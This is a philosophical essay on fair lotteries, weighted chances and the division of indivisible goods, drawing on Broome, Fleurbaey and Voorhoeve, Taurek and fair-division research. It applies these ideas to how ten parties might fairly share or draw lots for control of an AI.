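Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that Teresa would rightly use the safe medicine if she knew which child the risky one would favour. This would lower total utility from 1.65 to 1.6, but it would raise the worse-off child from 0.65 to 0.8. They then argue as follows:

1. If the risky medicine would favour Adam, the safe one is better.
2. If the risky medicine would favour Bill, the safe one is better.
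3. Teresa knows that it would favour one of them, so she should choose the safe one now.

More generally, if we know we would rightly rank two options the same way whatever we learned, we should already rank them that way. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve call this the Principle of Full Information.

If Teresa uses the risky medicine, she could tell the child who does badly that a guardian concerned only with that child's interests would have made the same choice. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that the guardian would have agreed only out of ignorance. If Teresa could easily have found out which child would lose, she could hardly defend her choice by saying that she had not checked. She cannot in fact find out, but she can work out that fully informed guardians would disagree with each other, and that she would side with the guardian of the child who was going to lose.

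Whether an option is better for everybody may also depend on how we identify people. "Adam" and "Bill" can each expect 0.825 from the risky medicine, but "the child who will see worse" is certain to get 0.65. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that ex ante Pareto is incompletely defined until we settle which descriptions count.

The full-information argument does not rule out taking risks in general. If Adam were the only child, Teresa would want the risky medicine in one state and the safe one in the other, so the principle would not apply. The argument also gives a utilitarian no reason to choose differently, since a utilitarian would use the risky medicine even knowing which child would lose.

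For an egalitarian, though, the argument extends easily to the ten parties. Suppose dividing the AI's work wastes some of its ability, so a tenth of control is worth only 0.09. Each party can expect 0.1 from the draw, so drawing lots is better by ex ante Pareto. But whichever ticket wins, the draw leaves one party with 1 and the other nine with nothing, while the split gives all ten 0.09. Anyone who cares only about final shares, and would choose the split after seeing the winning number, should also choose it before the draw.

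It may matter who is choosing. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow that if Adam and Bill had each appointed Teresa to look after his expected interests, she might well have good reason to do what both preferred. Public officials are often partly people's agents and partly responsible for distributing benefits justly. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits, though screening would have considerably helped women with undiagnosed cancer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think these officials had both roles, so the slight expected advantage to each woman of forgoing routine screening did not settle the matter. Someone arranging the use of an AI on behalf of ten parties would probably have both roles too.

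### Why chances still count

Taken alone, the full-information argument would also rule out Diamond's preference for the coin, since the toss and the outright gift end equally well whoever wins. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve avoid this conclusion by leaving open what counts as part of a result. Equal chances may matter only as a safeguard against favouritism, in which case Teresa has no reason to toss a coin if everyone knows she is impartial. Or fairness may require us to share out chances themselves. "Bill has 0.65 but had an even chance of 1" would then be a different result from "Bill has 0.65 and never had a chance", much as in Broome's redescription. Teresa would have to judge whether the loser's equal chance makes up for the loser's worse sight, and she can do that without knowing who the loser will be.

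*Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, 2012) gives egalitarians a reason to count chances. In its example, two boys, Albert and Bob, have impaired sight, worth 0.8. Unless a stranger intervenes, either one boy's sight will recover fully or one boy's sight will fall to, say, 0.7, with an equal chance of each. In one version of the case, Albert faces both possibilities. In the other, either Bob will recover or Albert will get worse.

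| Version | | If one boy recovers | If one boy gets worse | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert faces both | Albert | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| | Bob | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bob may gain, Albert may lose | Albert | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| | Bob | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The two versions produce the same pattern of results: one boy at 1 and the other at 0.8, or one at 0.7 and the other at 0.8. Someone who looks only at final results must therefore treat the versions alike. Yet if Albert faces both possibilities, the stranger can justify leaving things to chance by telling him that the gamble was worth taking for his own sake. If only Bob can gain, Albert runs a risk for Bob's sake and will end up worse off than Bob whatever happens. Because they are separate people, Bob's possible gain does not compensate Albert. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey suggest that egalitarians should explain the difference by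 counting inequality in expected utilities as well as inequality in results. This seems right to me, at least in this example.

They also sketch a different explanation, the Competing Claims View, on which inequality strengthens the claims of whoever is worse off when people's interests conflict, but is not bad in itself. *Egalitarianism about expected utility* argues that their measure of life chances has the same problems as average utilitarianism once the number of people can vary. Those problems do not arise here because the number of parties is fixed at ten.

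The example helps explain why a draw is better than an outright appointment. A party that loses the draw ran the risk of losing in return for its own chance of winning. If party 1 takes control without a draw, the other nine go without control for party 1's benefit and get no chance of winning in return.

Many people seem to care about both chances and outcomes. *Just Luck* (Cappelen, Konow and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on whether people judge the fairness of risk-taking by opportunities or by results. Many participants looked only at the opportunities people had beforehand, but most favoured some redistribution afterwards.

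### Weighing chances against results

Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, combines the two concerns in one formula. His example is a man who finds a single Super Bowl ticket and wonders whether to toss a coin for it with his brother. The value of a prospect to one participant is

V = δ × U(expected payoffs) + (1 − δ) × (expected value of U)

Here U is the participant's own payoff, minus a penalty α for each unit by which another person is ahead ("envy") and a penalty β for each unit by which another person is behind ("guilt"). The weight δ runs from 0, where only inequality in actual payoffs counts, to 1, where only inequality in expected payoffs counts. Together is worth ½ to Ann at every weight, while Apart is worth ½ − ½(1 − δ)(α + β). Apart is therefore worse for Ann unless δ is 1 or she does not mind inequality.

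Saito designed the formula partly to fit experiments in which people share their chances. In one, by Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni, 60 people could keep a euro, give it to the Red Cross, or let a 50-50 gamble decide, and a quarter chose the gamble. Saito proves that someone who minds being behind more than being ahead will share the chance equally only if δ is at least (1 + α − β)/(α + β). Since δ cannot exceed 1, β must be at least ½. Someone who dislikes being ahead that much would also share a divisible prize equally.

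To apply the formula to the ten parties, suppose each loses 0.1 for every unit another party is ahead of it and 0.05 for every unit another is behind it. After a draw, the winner's U is 1 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.55 and each loser's is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, so the expected value of U is 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.035. Everyone's expected payoff is 0.1, so U(expected payoffs) is 0.1. With δ = 0.8 the draw scores 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−0.035) = 0.073, and with δ = 0.2 it scores −0.008.

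Saito's formula describes a partly selfish participant, and party 1 would like to be appointed, so the table averages the scores of all ten parties. It also includes the option of nobody having the AI.

| Option | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Appoint party 1 | −0.035 | −0.035 |
| (b) Draw lots | 0.073 | −0.008 |
| (c) Split the steering | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nobody has the AI | 0 | 0 |

The split comes first at both weights. With δ = 0.8, it stays ahead even if dividing the work reduces the value of each share from 0.1 to 0.075. The draw beats the appointment at both weights, but its advantage shrinks to zero as δ approaches 0. With δ = 0.2, the draw scores below nobody having the AI, so the parties would rather go without it than draw lots. Levelling down is then recommended over the draw, not just counted as an improvement in one respect. The penalties here are invented, and smaller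 ones would remove this result, but people who put most of the weight on outcomes should check whether they would accept it.

### Fair before the draw and nearly fair after it

Computer scientists have looked for ways of dividing indivisible goods that are fair both before and after a draw. An allocation is *envy-free* if nobody prefers another person's bundle of goods to their own. Giving everything to one person at random is exactly envy-free ex ante, as Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020), in *Best of Both Worlds*, point out, because everyone faces the same lottery. Afterwards one person has everything. Since some envy is unavoidable when two people want a single good, Freeman and colleagues use a weaker standard for results, *envy-freeness up to one good*. Person i may envy person h, but removing some single good g from h's bundle must end the envy:

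vᵢ(i's bundle) ≥ vᵢ(h's bundle without g)

Here vᵢ is the value of a bundle to person i, which is the sum of the values of the goods in it.

*Simultaneously Achieving Ex-ante and Ex-post Fairness* (Aziz, 2020) has an example that shows how much the standard can add. Two people both like item a best, then b, then c. They could toss a coin for all three items, or toss a coin over who gets a and who gets b and c. If the items are worth 4, 3 and 2 to each person, both tosses give each an expected value of 4.5. After a toss for everything, the loser has 0 and the winner has 9. Removing item a from the winner's bundle still leaves 5, so the loser's envy remains. After the other toss, the person with a has 4 and envies a bundle worth 5, but removing b leaves only 2, which ends the envy.

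Freeman and colleagues proved that there is always a lottery that is exactly envy-free ex ante and produces only allocations that are envy-free up to one good. Aziz found a simpler method. Everyone "eats" their favourite remaining good at the same speed, and the fraction they eat becomes their chance of getting it. Nobody envies anyone else's chances, because everyone always eats what they like best. The algorithm then turns these chances into a lottery over allocations in which people receive goods in rounds, at most one each per round. One person, B, may prefer the good that another, A, received in the same round, but B likes each of her own goods at least as much as anything A received in a later round. If we set aside A's first good, B doesn't envy A, because she can match each of A's other goods with one she received a round earlier.

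Freeman and colleagues also proved that the guarantee is sometimes incompatible with full ex ante efficiency, in which case some other set of chances would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

These methods assume that people know what the goods are worth to them. Igarashi and Oh (2026), in *Fair Division of Lotteries*, study what happens when people find out only after the goods are divided. Tina fishes for tuna and Sam for salmon, and they must divide three fishing grounds. Two of the grounds each yield 5 tons of tuna and 5 tons of salmon. The third is unexplored, and for each species separately, there is a 1% chance that it holds 1,000 tons and a 99% chance that it holds none.

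- Tina takes both known grounds and Sam takes the unexplored one. Each expects 10 tons, so the allocation is envy-free ex ante. It is envy-free ex post only if the unexplored ground has salmon and no tuna, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.
- Each takes a known ground and Sam also gets the unexplored one. Tina expects 5 tons and would expect 15 from Sam's bundle, so she envies him ex ante. But there is no envy ex post unless the unexplored ground has tuna, so the probability of an envy-free result is 0.99.

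The figure of 0.99 makes the second allocation look somewhat better than it is, because it leaves out how much Tina would miss out on in the remaining cases. A coin toss would improve this allocation. If Tina and Sam each take a known ground and toss for the unexplored one, each expects 5 + ½ × 10 = 10 tons, neither envies the other beforehand, and the probability of an envy-free result is still 0.99. Igarashi and Oh prove that the conflict disappears when the uncertainty is less extreme, such as when catches follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting random events. Some parts of an AI's work may be more like the unexplored ground. A line of research could produce nothing, or it could give whoever directs it a decisive lead over everyone else.

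When the only good is control of everything, envy-freeness up to one good guarantees nothing. A losing party has nothing, and the winner has one good. Removing that good leaves the winner with nothing too, so the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. It holds no matter who has control or how they got it, so appointing party 1 satisfies it just as drawing lots does. Freeman and colleagues note that the standard is also met automatically whenever each person receives exactly one item.

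Dividing control into more pieces, whether by subject or over time, would make the guarantee nontrivial. With a thousand equally valuable areas of work, no party could envy another by more than a thousandth of the total. But control, as defined at the start, includes the power to overrule everyone else, and this power does not fit the assumption that a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. Suppose the ten goods are nine areas of work and the right to overrule decisions in all of them, and each party gets one. The allocation is envy-free up to one good, yet nine parties direct their areas only as long as the tenth allows it.

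## One kidney and two patients with unequal claims: Broome's weighted lottery

In the cases so far, everyone who wanted the good had an equally strong claim to it, but real claims often differ. One partner may have done most of the work on a project, or one patient may be ill through bad luck and another partly through carelessness. John Broome's theory of fairness also covers unequal claims, and it leads him to a view that many philosophers reject. He thinks the person with the weaker claim should sometimes get a smaller chance at the good rather than no chance, even though we could simply give it to the person with the stronger claim.

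In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), Broome argued that utilitarianism does not adequately explain when fairness calls for a random choice. He developed his own explanation there and in *Fairness* (1990).

### What a claim is

Wintein and Heilmann (2018), in *Dividing the indivisible*, illustrate the theory with two patients, Ann and Bonny, who will both die without a transplant, and only one kidney is available. Ann would live another 25 years with it and Bonny another 20. The five extra years are a reason to choose Ann, but on Broome's view they do not strengthen her claim, which depends only on what others owe her. The doctors owe it to each woman to save her life, so the two claims are equal, and the extra years count only towards the general good. Likewise, if Bonny were about to cure a disease, the benefit to future patients would be a reason to save her but would not strengthen her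 claim to the kidney.

Broome mentions needs, rights and debts of gratitude as sources of claims, but does not give a full account of them. Need alone is not enough to create a claim. In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller imagines needing an onion for dinner. He may have a claim on a neighbour he has helped, but hardly on anyone else.

A lottery has nothing to do with fairness when nobody has a claim. *The Fairness of Lotteries* (Veldhuijzen 2022) quotes Broome's remark that we do not toss a coin between two restaurants "to be fair to restaurants". Drawing lots is also quick and cheap, spares officials a painful decision, makes rejection easier to bear and leaves less room for abuse. Broome sets these advantages aside because they are good reasons to hold a lottery but do not explain why it is fair.

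### From shares to chances

Broome's purely comparative rule is that claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, give the example of Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. Both men lent him money, so their claims are equally strong, though the amounts differ. Romeo treats them fairly if he pays 10 and 30, because each then gets half of what he is due. By Broome's rule, paying 5 and 15, or nothing at all, is also fair. Broome agrees that Romeo should pay as much as he can, but considers this a separate moral requirement. Wintein and Heilmann think it is part of fairness, since Abram can complain about being 10 short whatever Benvolio gets.

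In another of their examples, the claims differ in strength. Anna has spent one day a week on a joint project and Beta has spent three. The finished project is worth 20. Beta's claim is three times as strong as Anna's, so Beta should get 15 and Anna 5.

Suppose the good is a kidney again, and Ann's claim is three times as strong as Bonny's. For example, Ann's illness might be bad luck, while Bonny's is probably related to an irresponsible way of life. Nobody can usefully give Ann three quarters of a kidney and Bonny a quarter, so the only way to satisfy both claims in proportion is to satisfy neither, by destroying the kidney.

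Broome's solution is to apply the proportions to chances. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, writes the rule so that one fraction gives both a person's share of a divisible good and their chance of an indivisible one:

sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the strength of person i's claim. Ann's chance is 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent, and Bonny's is 25 per cent. These chances are the surrogate satisfaction Broome has in mind. He thinks they achieve some fairness but not perfect fairness, since one woman will still get the whole kidney and the other nothing.

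### When the general good matters more

Destroying the kidney would be perfectly fair on this theory, but it would plainly be wrong. Broome can accept this because he treats fairness as one good among several, and other goods can outweigh it. In the original case, where the claims are equal, the fairest option is to destroy the kidney and the most beneficial is to give it to Ann. Broome favours tossing a coin as a compromise, but not when more is at stake. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) holds that a toss is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five without tossing.

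Broome's view therefore does not require a lottery whenever equal claims conflict. As Piller explains, the benefit of using the good has to outweigh the unfairness of an unequal result. It clearly does when a doctor can save one of two lives. But two children who cannot agree on a Sunday outing may both prefer staying at home to seeing the other win a coin toss, and Piller thinks they have a point about fairness. He adds that two rival states might feel the same about a prestigious project. Parties sharing an AI could be in a similar position if each feared the others' plans for it. The benefit of letting one of them control it might then be too small, or too doubtful, to justify a draw.

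### When the weaker claimant wins

In one of every four such draws, on average, Bonny gets the kidney and Ann dies, although her claim was three times as strong. Wintein and Heilmann suggest measuring how unfair a result is by its distance from the proportional shares, which here are 0.75 of a kidney for Ann and 0.25 for Bonny. A simple version adds up how far people fall below their shares. If Ann gets the kidney, Bonny is 0.25 short. If Bonny gets it, Ann is 0.75 short, so this result is three times as unfair. We can measure a shortfall in chances the same way.

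| Option | Expected shortfall in outcome | Shortfall in chances |
|---|---|---|
| Give the kidney to Ann | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weighted lottery (75% and 25%) | 0.375 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Give the kidney to Bonny | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The weighted lottery does better than the coin toss in both columns. Compared with giving the kidney to Ann, it is fairer in its chances but less fair in its expected result. Broome offers no formula for weighing these against each other. If a shortfall in outcome matters w times as much as an equal shortfall in chances, the total weighted shortfall is 0.25w + 0.25 for giving the kidney to Ann and 0.375w for the lottery. The two are equal when w is 2, so anyone who gives outcomes more than twice the weight of chances should give Ann the kidney without a draw.

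The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that weighted lotteries are absurd when claims are very unequal. Suppose one patient needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save a little finger. If a life matters about a thousand times as much as a finger, Broome's rule seems to give the first patient a 999 in 1,000 chance of getting the medicine. Hooker asks why we should take any risk of letting her die.

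Piller shares Hooker's verdict but denies that it counts against Broome. The medicine would do one patient far more good than the other, so the example mixes fairness with benefit. Piller prefers a case in which two colleagues finish a task early and one can go home. If one did nine times as much work, sending the other home would be very unfair, and denying them a 10 per cent chance is a small loss by comparison. But if they did 51 and 49 per cent of the work, sending the first home without a lottery takes away the second's 49 per cent chance because of a trivial difference. Piller concludes that weighted lotteries are fair overall only when claims are of similar strength.

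The arithmetic partly supports him. For two people whose proportional shares are p and 1 − p, with p the larger, the lottery is fairer as long as w is below 1/(2p − 1). This limit is 50 when the shares are 51 and 49 per cent, and 1.25 when they are 90 and 10 per cent. But if outcomes and chances matter equally (w = 1), the lottery is always fairer, even between a life and a finger. To avoid Hooker's objection, Broome has to say that outcomes matter more than chances. Piller is right that Broome can say this, but the theory then gives less guidance than the simple rule of proportional chances seemed to.

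The number of claimants also matters. Suppose party 1's claim to the AI is three times as strong as each of the other nine parties' claims. The strengths add up to 12, so party 1's chance is 3/12, or 25 per cent, and the others have about 8 per cent each. Party 1 will probably lose, yet the case for a lottery is stronger than it was for Ann and Bonny, because appointing party 1 would pass over nine claims with a combined strength three times its own. If party 1 is appointed, the shortfalls are 0.75 in outcome and 0.75 in chances. Under the lottery they are 0.875 and 0, so the lottery is fairer unless w is above 6. This assumes that nine small shortfalls add up to a large one, and Broome is wary of adding up different people's claims in this way.

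Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues that no amount of fairness in chances can make up for a less fair outcome. We should first make the outcome as fair as we can, and consider chances only to choose between options that are equally fair in outcome. In his example, Dillon has a claim of strength 6 and Emma a claim of strength 4 to a good worth 100. Lazenby ranks the options from fairest to least fair:

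1. Give 60 to Dillon and 40 to Emma.
2. Destroy the good.
3. Give all of it to Dillon.
4. Hold a lottery with chances of 60 and 40 per cent.
5. Toss a coin.
6. Give all of it to Emma.

Lazenby therefore agrees with Hooker about the medicine, and he can still recommend a coin toss when claims are exactly equal. But on his view, a tiny difference between two claims takes the person with the weaker claim from an even chance to no chance. Broome thought this implausible. He argued that if lotteries were fair only between exactly equal claims, even the slightest difference in strength would outweigh all the fairness a lottery can bring.

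Wintein and Heilmann reply that small margins often settle things fairly, as with gold medals and seats in parliament. But under the rules of a race, the gold medal goes to whoever finishes first, so a runner who finishes a hundredth of a second behind has no claim to it, rather than a slightly weaker one. Two patients who need the same kidney both have claims to it, and Broome's intuition seems better in that case.

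### Several goods and no weighted lottery

Lazenby's view is easy to apply to one kidney but harder to apply to several indivisible goods. Suppose Jones has promised nine computers to Smith, eight to Brown and three to Clark, but has only four. Their proportional shares are 1.8, 1.6 and 0.6. Under a rule that Curtis proposed in 2014, Smith and Brown first get one computer each. A lottery then allocates the other two, with chances equal to the remaining fractions, which are 80 per cent for Smith and 60 per cent each for Brown and Clark.

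Wintein and Heilmann think that Lazenby's view leads most naturally to the *largest remainder method*, which has no weighted lottery. The leftover computers go to the people with the largest fractions, so Smith gets a second one, and Brown and Clark toss a coin for the last. They show that this method produces three paradoxes:

- **More to share, but less for one person.** A will leaves six horses to Alice, six to Bob and one to Charlie, but thieves steal most of them. With five horses left, the three heirs get 2, 2 and 1. If a sixth horse turns up, they get 3, 3 and 0.
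- **One person leaves with a fair share.** A will leaves 11 horses to Alice, 89 to Bob and 5 to Charlie, and only 15 remain. They get 1, 13 and 1. Charlie takes his horse and goes. If the executor now applies the same method to the other 14 horses, Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 12.
- **Others ask for less.** Alice, Bob and Charlie have booked six, six and one horses at a stable that has only five, so they get 2, 2 and 1. Alice and Bob then reduce their bookings to five and three. Now they get 3, 2 and 0, so Alice gains a horse by asking for fewer and Charlie loses his without changing anything.

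The paradoxes arise because the largest remainder method allocates the last horses by comparing leftover fractions, whose order can change when the number of horses or the set of claims changes. Under Curtis's rule, by contrast, Charlie's chance of a horse rises from 38 to 46 per cent when the sixth horse becomes available, and from 38 to 56 per cent when the others reduce their bookings.

Wintein and Heilmann's own solution comes from the mathematics of *apportionment*, which is used, for example, to divide seats in the US House of Representatives among the states. They recommend Webster's method, which divides every claim by the same number, rounds each result to the nearest whole number, and adjusts the divisor until the results add up to what is available. For the first will, with five horses left, dividing by 2.4 gives 2.5, 2.5 and about 0.42. Charlie gets nothing, and Alice and Bob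 toss a coin for who gets three horses and who gets two. With six horses, Charlie still gets nothing, so the extra horse does him no harm. The mathematicians Balinski and Young proved that methods of this type avoid all three paradoxes, and found that Webster's is the only one that favours neither large claims nor small ones.

Webster's method would be useful if the parties could divide an AI's work into many pieces. With twelve equal areas of work and the strengths above, party 1 would get three areas and every other party would get one. But with a single AI, the method gives it to the party with the strongest claim, however small its lead, and uses a lottery only to break ties. The method solves a problem with Lazenby's view, but Broome's objection to that view still applies.

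### What the losing claimant has received

Suppose Bonny has a 25 per cent chance in the weighted draw and loses. Philosophers disagree about whether that chance was worth anything to her. In *The equality of lotteries*, Saunders (2008) defends using an equal chance as a surrogate for an equal claim, and also calls the chance itself a benefit, since almost everyone would rather have a chance than none. David Wasserman and Peter Stone deny that a chance benefits people who lose. Wasserman thinks a lottery can express its participants' equal standing but does not make the distribution any fairer.

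Henning's *From Choice to Chance?* gives several arguments against treating chances as benefits. In one, several hungry people want the same can of food. An official could give everyone a can opener and then decide who gets the can, or give one person both. If the official hands out openers first, everybody has a reason to take one. Yet it would be a bad joke to tell those who get no food that at least they got an opener. Wanting something at one stage of a procedure does not show that we benefit from the procedure.

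Henning also argues that counting the chance as a good counts it twice. You and a stranger both need rescuing, and the rescuer can save only one of you. She could toss a coin, or save the person whose name she wrote down earlier, which you think is as likely to be yours as the stranger's. Either way, your prospects of survival are the same. If the chance provided by the coin were a further good, you should prefer the toss even at a slightly lower probability of survival, which seems absurd. Some people do prefer known odds, as in the urn puzzle that Bradley and Stefánsson discuss, but Henning attributes this to a dislike of uncertainty about the odds.

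The chance seems to count for even less after the draw. Suppose you lose the toss, and the authorities then offer to cancel it and hold another with worse odds for you. You would gladly accept, even though this would mean you never really had the original 50 per cent chance.

These arguments work well against the idea that a chance is a kind of consolation prize, but Piller replies that Broome never needed that idea. Critics have confused Broome's view with one defended by the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, that a lottery divides an indivisible good into equal probabilistic shares. Piller calls this a division in name only, because one person still gets the whole kidney after the chances are divided, whereas nothing is left of a cake once it has been shared out. On Piller's reading, Broome is concerned with how the person in charge treats the claimants. A lottery gives people with equal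 claims equal chances but unequal results, so it is fairer than simply picking someone and less fair than giving the kidney to nobody.

This reading fits Broome's 1984 paper, where he wrote that random selection treats people equally "to a degree". It fits his 1990 paper less well, because there he wrote that a lottery achieves this partial fairness only if a chance counts as surrogate satisfaction of a person's claim. Piller also needs to explain why equal chances are a relevant form of equal treatment when equal numbers of can openers are not. A plausible answer is that chances help determine who gets the good, while the openers don't affect who gets the can. But this supports only the modest conclusion that Bonny, who lost the lottery and still has no kidney, can truly say that the doctors took account of her claim.

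Lazenby thinks a lost chance must count for more than this. If one person has already had a chance, that seems to be a reason to give the next one to somebody else, and he argues that Wasserman cannot explain why. *Fairness, Benefiting by Lottery and the Chancy Satisfaction of Moral Claims* (Vong 2015) defends a distinction between procedural and benefit claims. This distinction may be the best way to describe Bonny's position, since it lets her acknowledge the chance without giving up her claim to the kidney.

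### Impartiality without a lottery

Henning argues more broadly against the principle that we must hold a lottery when equal claims conflict. Some philosophers defend it by saying that a lottery keeps out bad reasons, such as racism or favouritism. Henning replies that many other procedures do too. Kornhauser and Sager describe rolling a 365-sided die to select a day of the year and choosing the person whose birthday comes next. If A's birthday is a week before B's, A has a far better chance, but nobody has favoured A. A rescuer could also save whoever blinks next, or just pick someone, as we do when we ask a stranger in a crowd for the time. Henning claims only that nobody has shown lotteries to be obligatory, not that they are wrong.

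He grants that picking consoles the loser less than a fair lottery does. After a lottery, the rescuer can tell the loser that both had the same chance, but after picking she can say only that she had no particular reason for her choice. This would probably be worse among rivals for control of an AI, because the losers could watch a public draw but would have to trust that whoever picked the winner had no reason.

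Another of Henning's arguments is a bigger problem for Broome than Henning suggests. Henning argues that prejudice can affect a decision before anyone proposes a lottery, because a sexist official is unlikely to recognise that a man and a woman have equal claims. This is a limited problem for equal lotteries, where the official only has to decide who may enter. In a weighted lottery the official also sets each person's chance, and could favour a friend considerably while conducting the draw itself honestly.

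### Putting numbers on claims

James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood argue that even an unbiased official would find it nearly impossible to calculate the right weights. In one case, one patient will die without a medicine and another will lose a finger. In a second case, the other patient will lose an arm instead. The patient who would lose an arm surely deserves a higher chance than the one who would lose a finger, but it is hard to say how much higher. They conclude that fairness cannot require weighted lotteries, because it cannot require the impossible.

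Sharadin has three replies. First, we need to know only the relative strengths of the claims. If two dying patients have equal claims, we can give them equal chances without knowing how strong those claims are, and if one claim is twice as strong as the other, we can set the odds at two to one. Second, dividing money in proportion to people's unequal claims requires the same information, and no one concludes from this that such a division is unfair. Third, he distinguishes a standard from our ability to meet it. Few people could state exactly how confident they are in each of their beliefs, but this does not refute the rules of probability as a standard for rational belief. If we cannot measure claims exactly, we should look for rules of thumb that come close.

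The second reply is weaker against someone like Lazenby. Every theory needs numbers to divide money, but to allocate one kidney Lazenby needs to know only whose claim is stronger. A weighted lottery does require more information in the very cases Broome designed it for.

Piller considers the possibility that there is no precise fact about how much worse it is to lose an arm than a finger. He would put the fair chance for the person with the arm at stake somewhere between about 75 and 98 per cent, and suggests choosing a number from that range at random before holding the lottery. This does not avoid the need for precision, because if every number in the range is equally likely, the two steps together give that person an 86.5 per cent chance, the same as choosing the midpoint. The range does at least show how far the parties could reasonably disagree.

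### Who has a stronger claim to direct an AI?

Broome's rule converts the strength of each claim into a chance of winning, but it does not determine how strong each claim is. Before ten parties could hold a weighted draw for control of an AI, they would have to agree on what gives a party a claim to direct it.

Contribution is the most natural candidate, because it resembles the case of Anna and Beta. If one party paid for three times as much computing power as another, we might give it three times the chance. It is harder to compare money with research, or with the writing that developers used to train the AI. Before comparing claims, we also need to ask what they are claims to, a question Piller raises about medicine. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, young patients have stronger claims than old ones, but if they have a claim only to treatment, age makes no difference. Similarly,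 the parties that built an AI may have a claim to use it or to share in the income without having a claim to overrule everyone else. Someone who paid for most of a hospital could reasonably expect the money back, but paying would not give them a stronger claim to decide which patients to treat.

Basing claims to control on need raises much the same difficulty. A poor country might badly need medicines that an AI could develop, and others might owe it those medicines. But whoever controlled the AI could provide them, so the country has a claim to the medicines and only an indirect claim to control.

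If Broome is right about Ann's five extra years, a party's stake (how much it would gain by winning or lose by losing) is a weak basis for a claim. A larger benefit is a reason to favour a party, but others do not necessarily owe it that benefit. If they did, the party with the most ambitious plans would get the best odds.

Exposure to risk seems a better basis. People who would suffer if the AI went wrong can say that others owe them a say before endangering them. But a right to veto dangerous uses might satisfy this claim better than a chance of directing everything the AI does. And if everybody's life is in danger, the claims are as equal as those of the two dying patients, which again supports equal chances, at least if we ignore how many people each party contains.

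The parties might try to combine several of these grounds. Suppose that one party's claim is three times as strong as another's on contribution, and a third as strong on exposure. If contribution has weight v and exposure has weight 1 − v, the first party's chance is 0.75v + 0.25(1 − v), or 0.25 + 0.5v, which ranges from 25 to 75 per cent. The first party would benefit from a high v and the second from a low one, and they could not find the right value by measuring computing budgets or risks. They could settle on equal chances, but for these two parties that is the same as setting v at one half, so they would still be judging how much each ground matters.

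## One person or five: whether a larger group should have a larger chance

So far each party has counted once, however many people it contains. But if one party speaks for ninety people and another for ten, it is not obvious that they should have the same chance of directing the AI. Philosophers have studied the effect of numbers mainly through a rescue case. A rescuer has a limited supply of a drug that six strangers need to survive. One of them needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. In the weighted draw for a kidney, chances differed because some claims were stronger. Here all six claims are equally strong, so any difference in chances must come from the size of the group.

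The rescuer has at least four ways to choose:

| Procedure | Chance that the one survives | Chance that the five survive | Expected number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Hold a lottery in proportion to numbers | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4.33 |
| Draw one name and save that person's whole group | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4.33 |
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |

### The case for a coin

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argued that the rescuer has no duty to save the five. He first supposed that the one person, David, owns the drug. David would do nothing wrong by taking it himself, because death would be as great a loss to him as to any of the others. Taurek inferred that a friend of David's who owned the drug would also do nothing wrong by giving it to him. But if five deaths were so much worse than one that any impartial person had a duty to prevent them, liking David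 would be a feeble excuse for ignoring that duty, so Taurek concluded that there is no such duty.

Taurek argues this because he refuses to add up different people's losses. If someone tells David that five deaths are worse than his own, he can ask for whom they are worse. Each of the five would lose one life, as he would, and nobody would lose five. Similarly, many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine. Taurek would therefore toss a coin to decide whether to save one stranger or five, and he would do the same for one or fifty.

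The inference from David to his friend is doubtful. People may have a special permission to put their own lives first, and that permission need not extend to someone else who holds the drug. Taurek considers a case where B can save either C's life or B's own arm. Many people would let B keep the arm, but would expect a bystander with the same choice to save C's life. Taurek denies that the bystander must do so, which is hard to accept.

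Taurek said that he would toss a coin, but did not say that everyone must. Doggett, in *What Is Wrong with Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, reads him this way, and so does Henning, who points out that tossing a coin can't be compulsory if a rescuer may save David just because she likes him. Henning adds that, if his own doubts about compulsory lotteries are right, anyone who rejects the duty to save the five must also accept that a rescuer may save the one without tossing a coin. Many people who favor the coin toss would probably not accept that.

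### Chances in proportion to numbers

T. M. Scanlon objected that tossing a coin gives no weight to some of the people in danger. Suppose a rescuer is about to toss a coin to decide whether to save A or B when she notices C beside B. If she tosses it anyway, C's presence has made no difference. Scanlon took this as a reason to save the larger group. Ben Saunders replies that always saving the larger group has the same fault. With three people on one side and one on the other, a second person joining the smaller side changes nothing. Under a proportional lottery, every arrival changes the odds, from 50:50 for one against one to 67:33 for two against one and 75:25 for three against one. If someone then joins the smaller side, the odds become 60:40.

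Frances Kamm discusses this procedure and offers several arguments for it, and Saunders defends it. Jens Timmermann reaches the same odds without giving groups any role in the draw. He would put all six names in a hat, draw one, save that person, and then save anyone else whom the same course of action can save. Timmermann considers this lottery morally required, whereas the coin toss in Taurek's argument is not.

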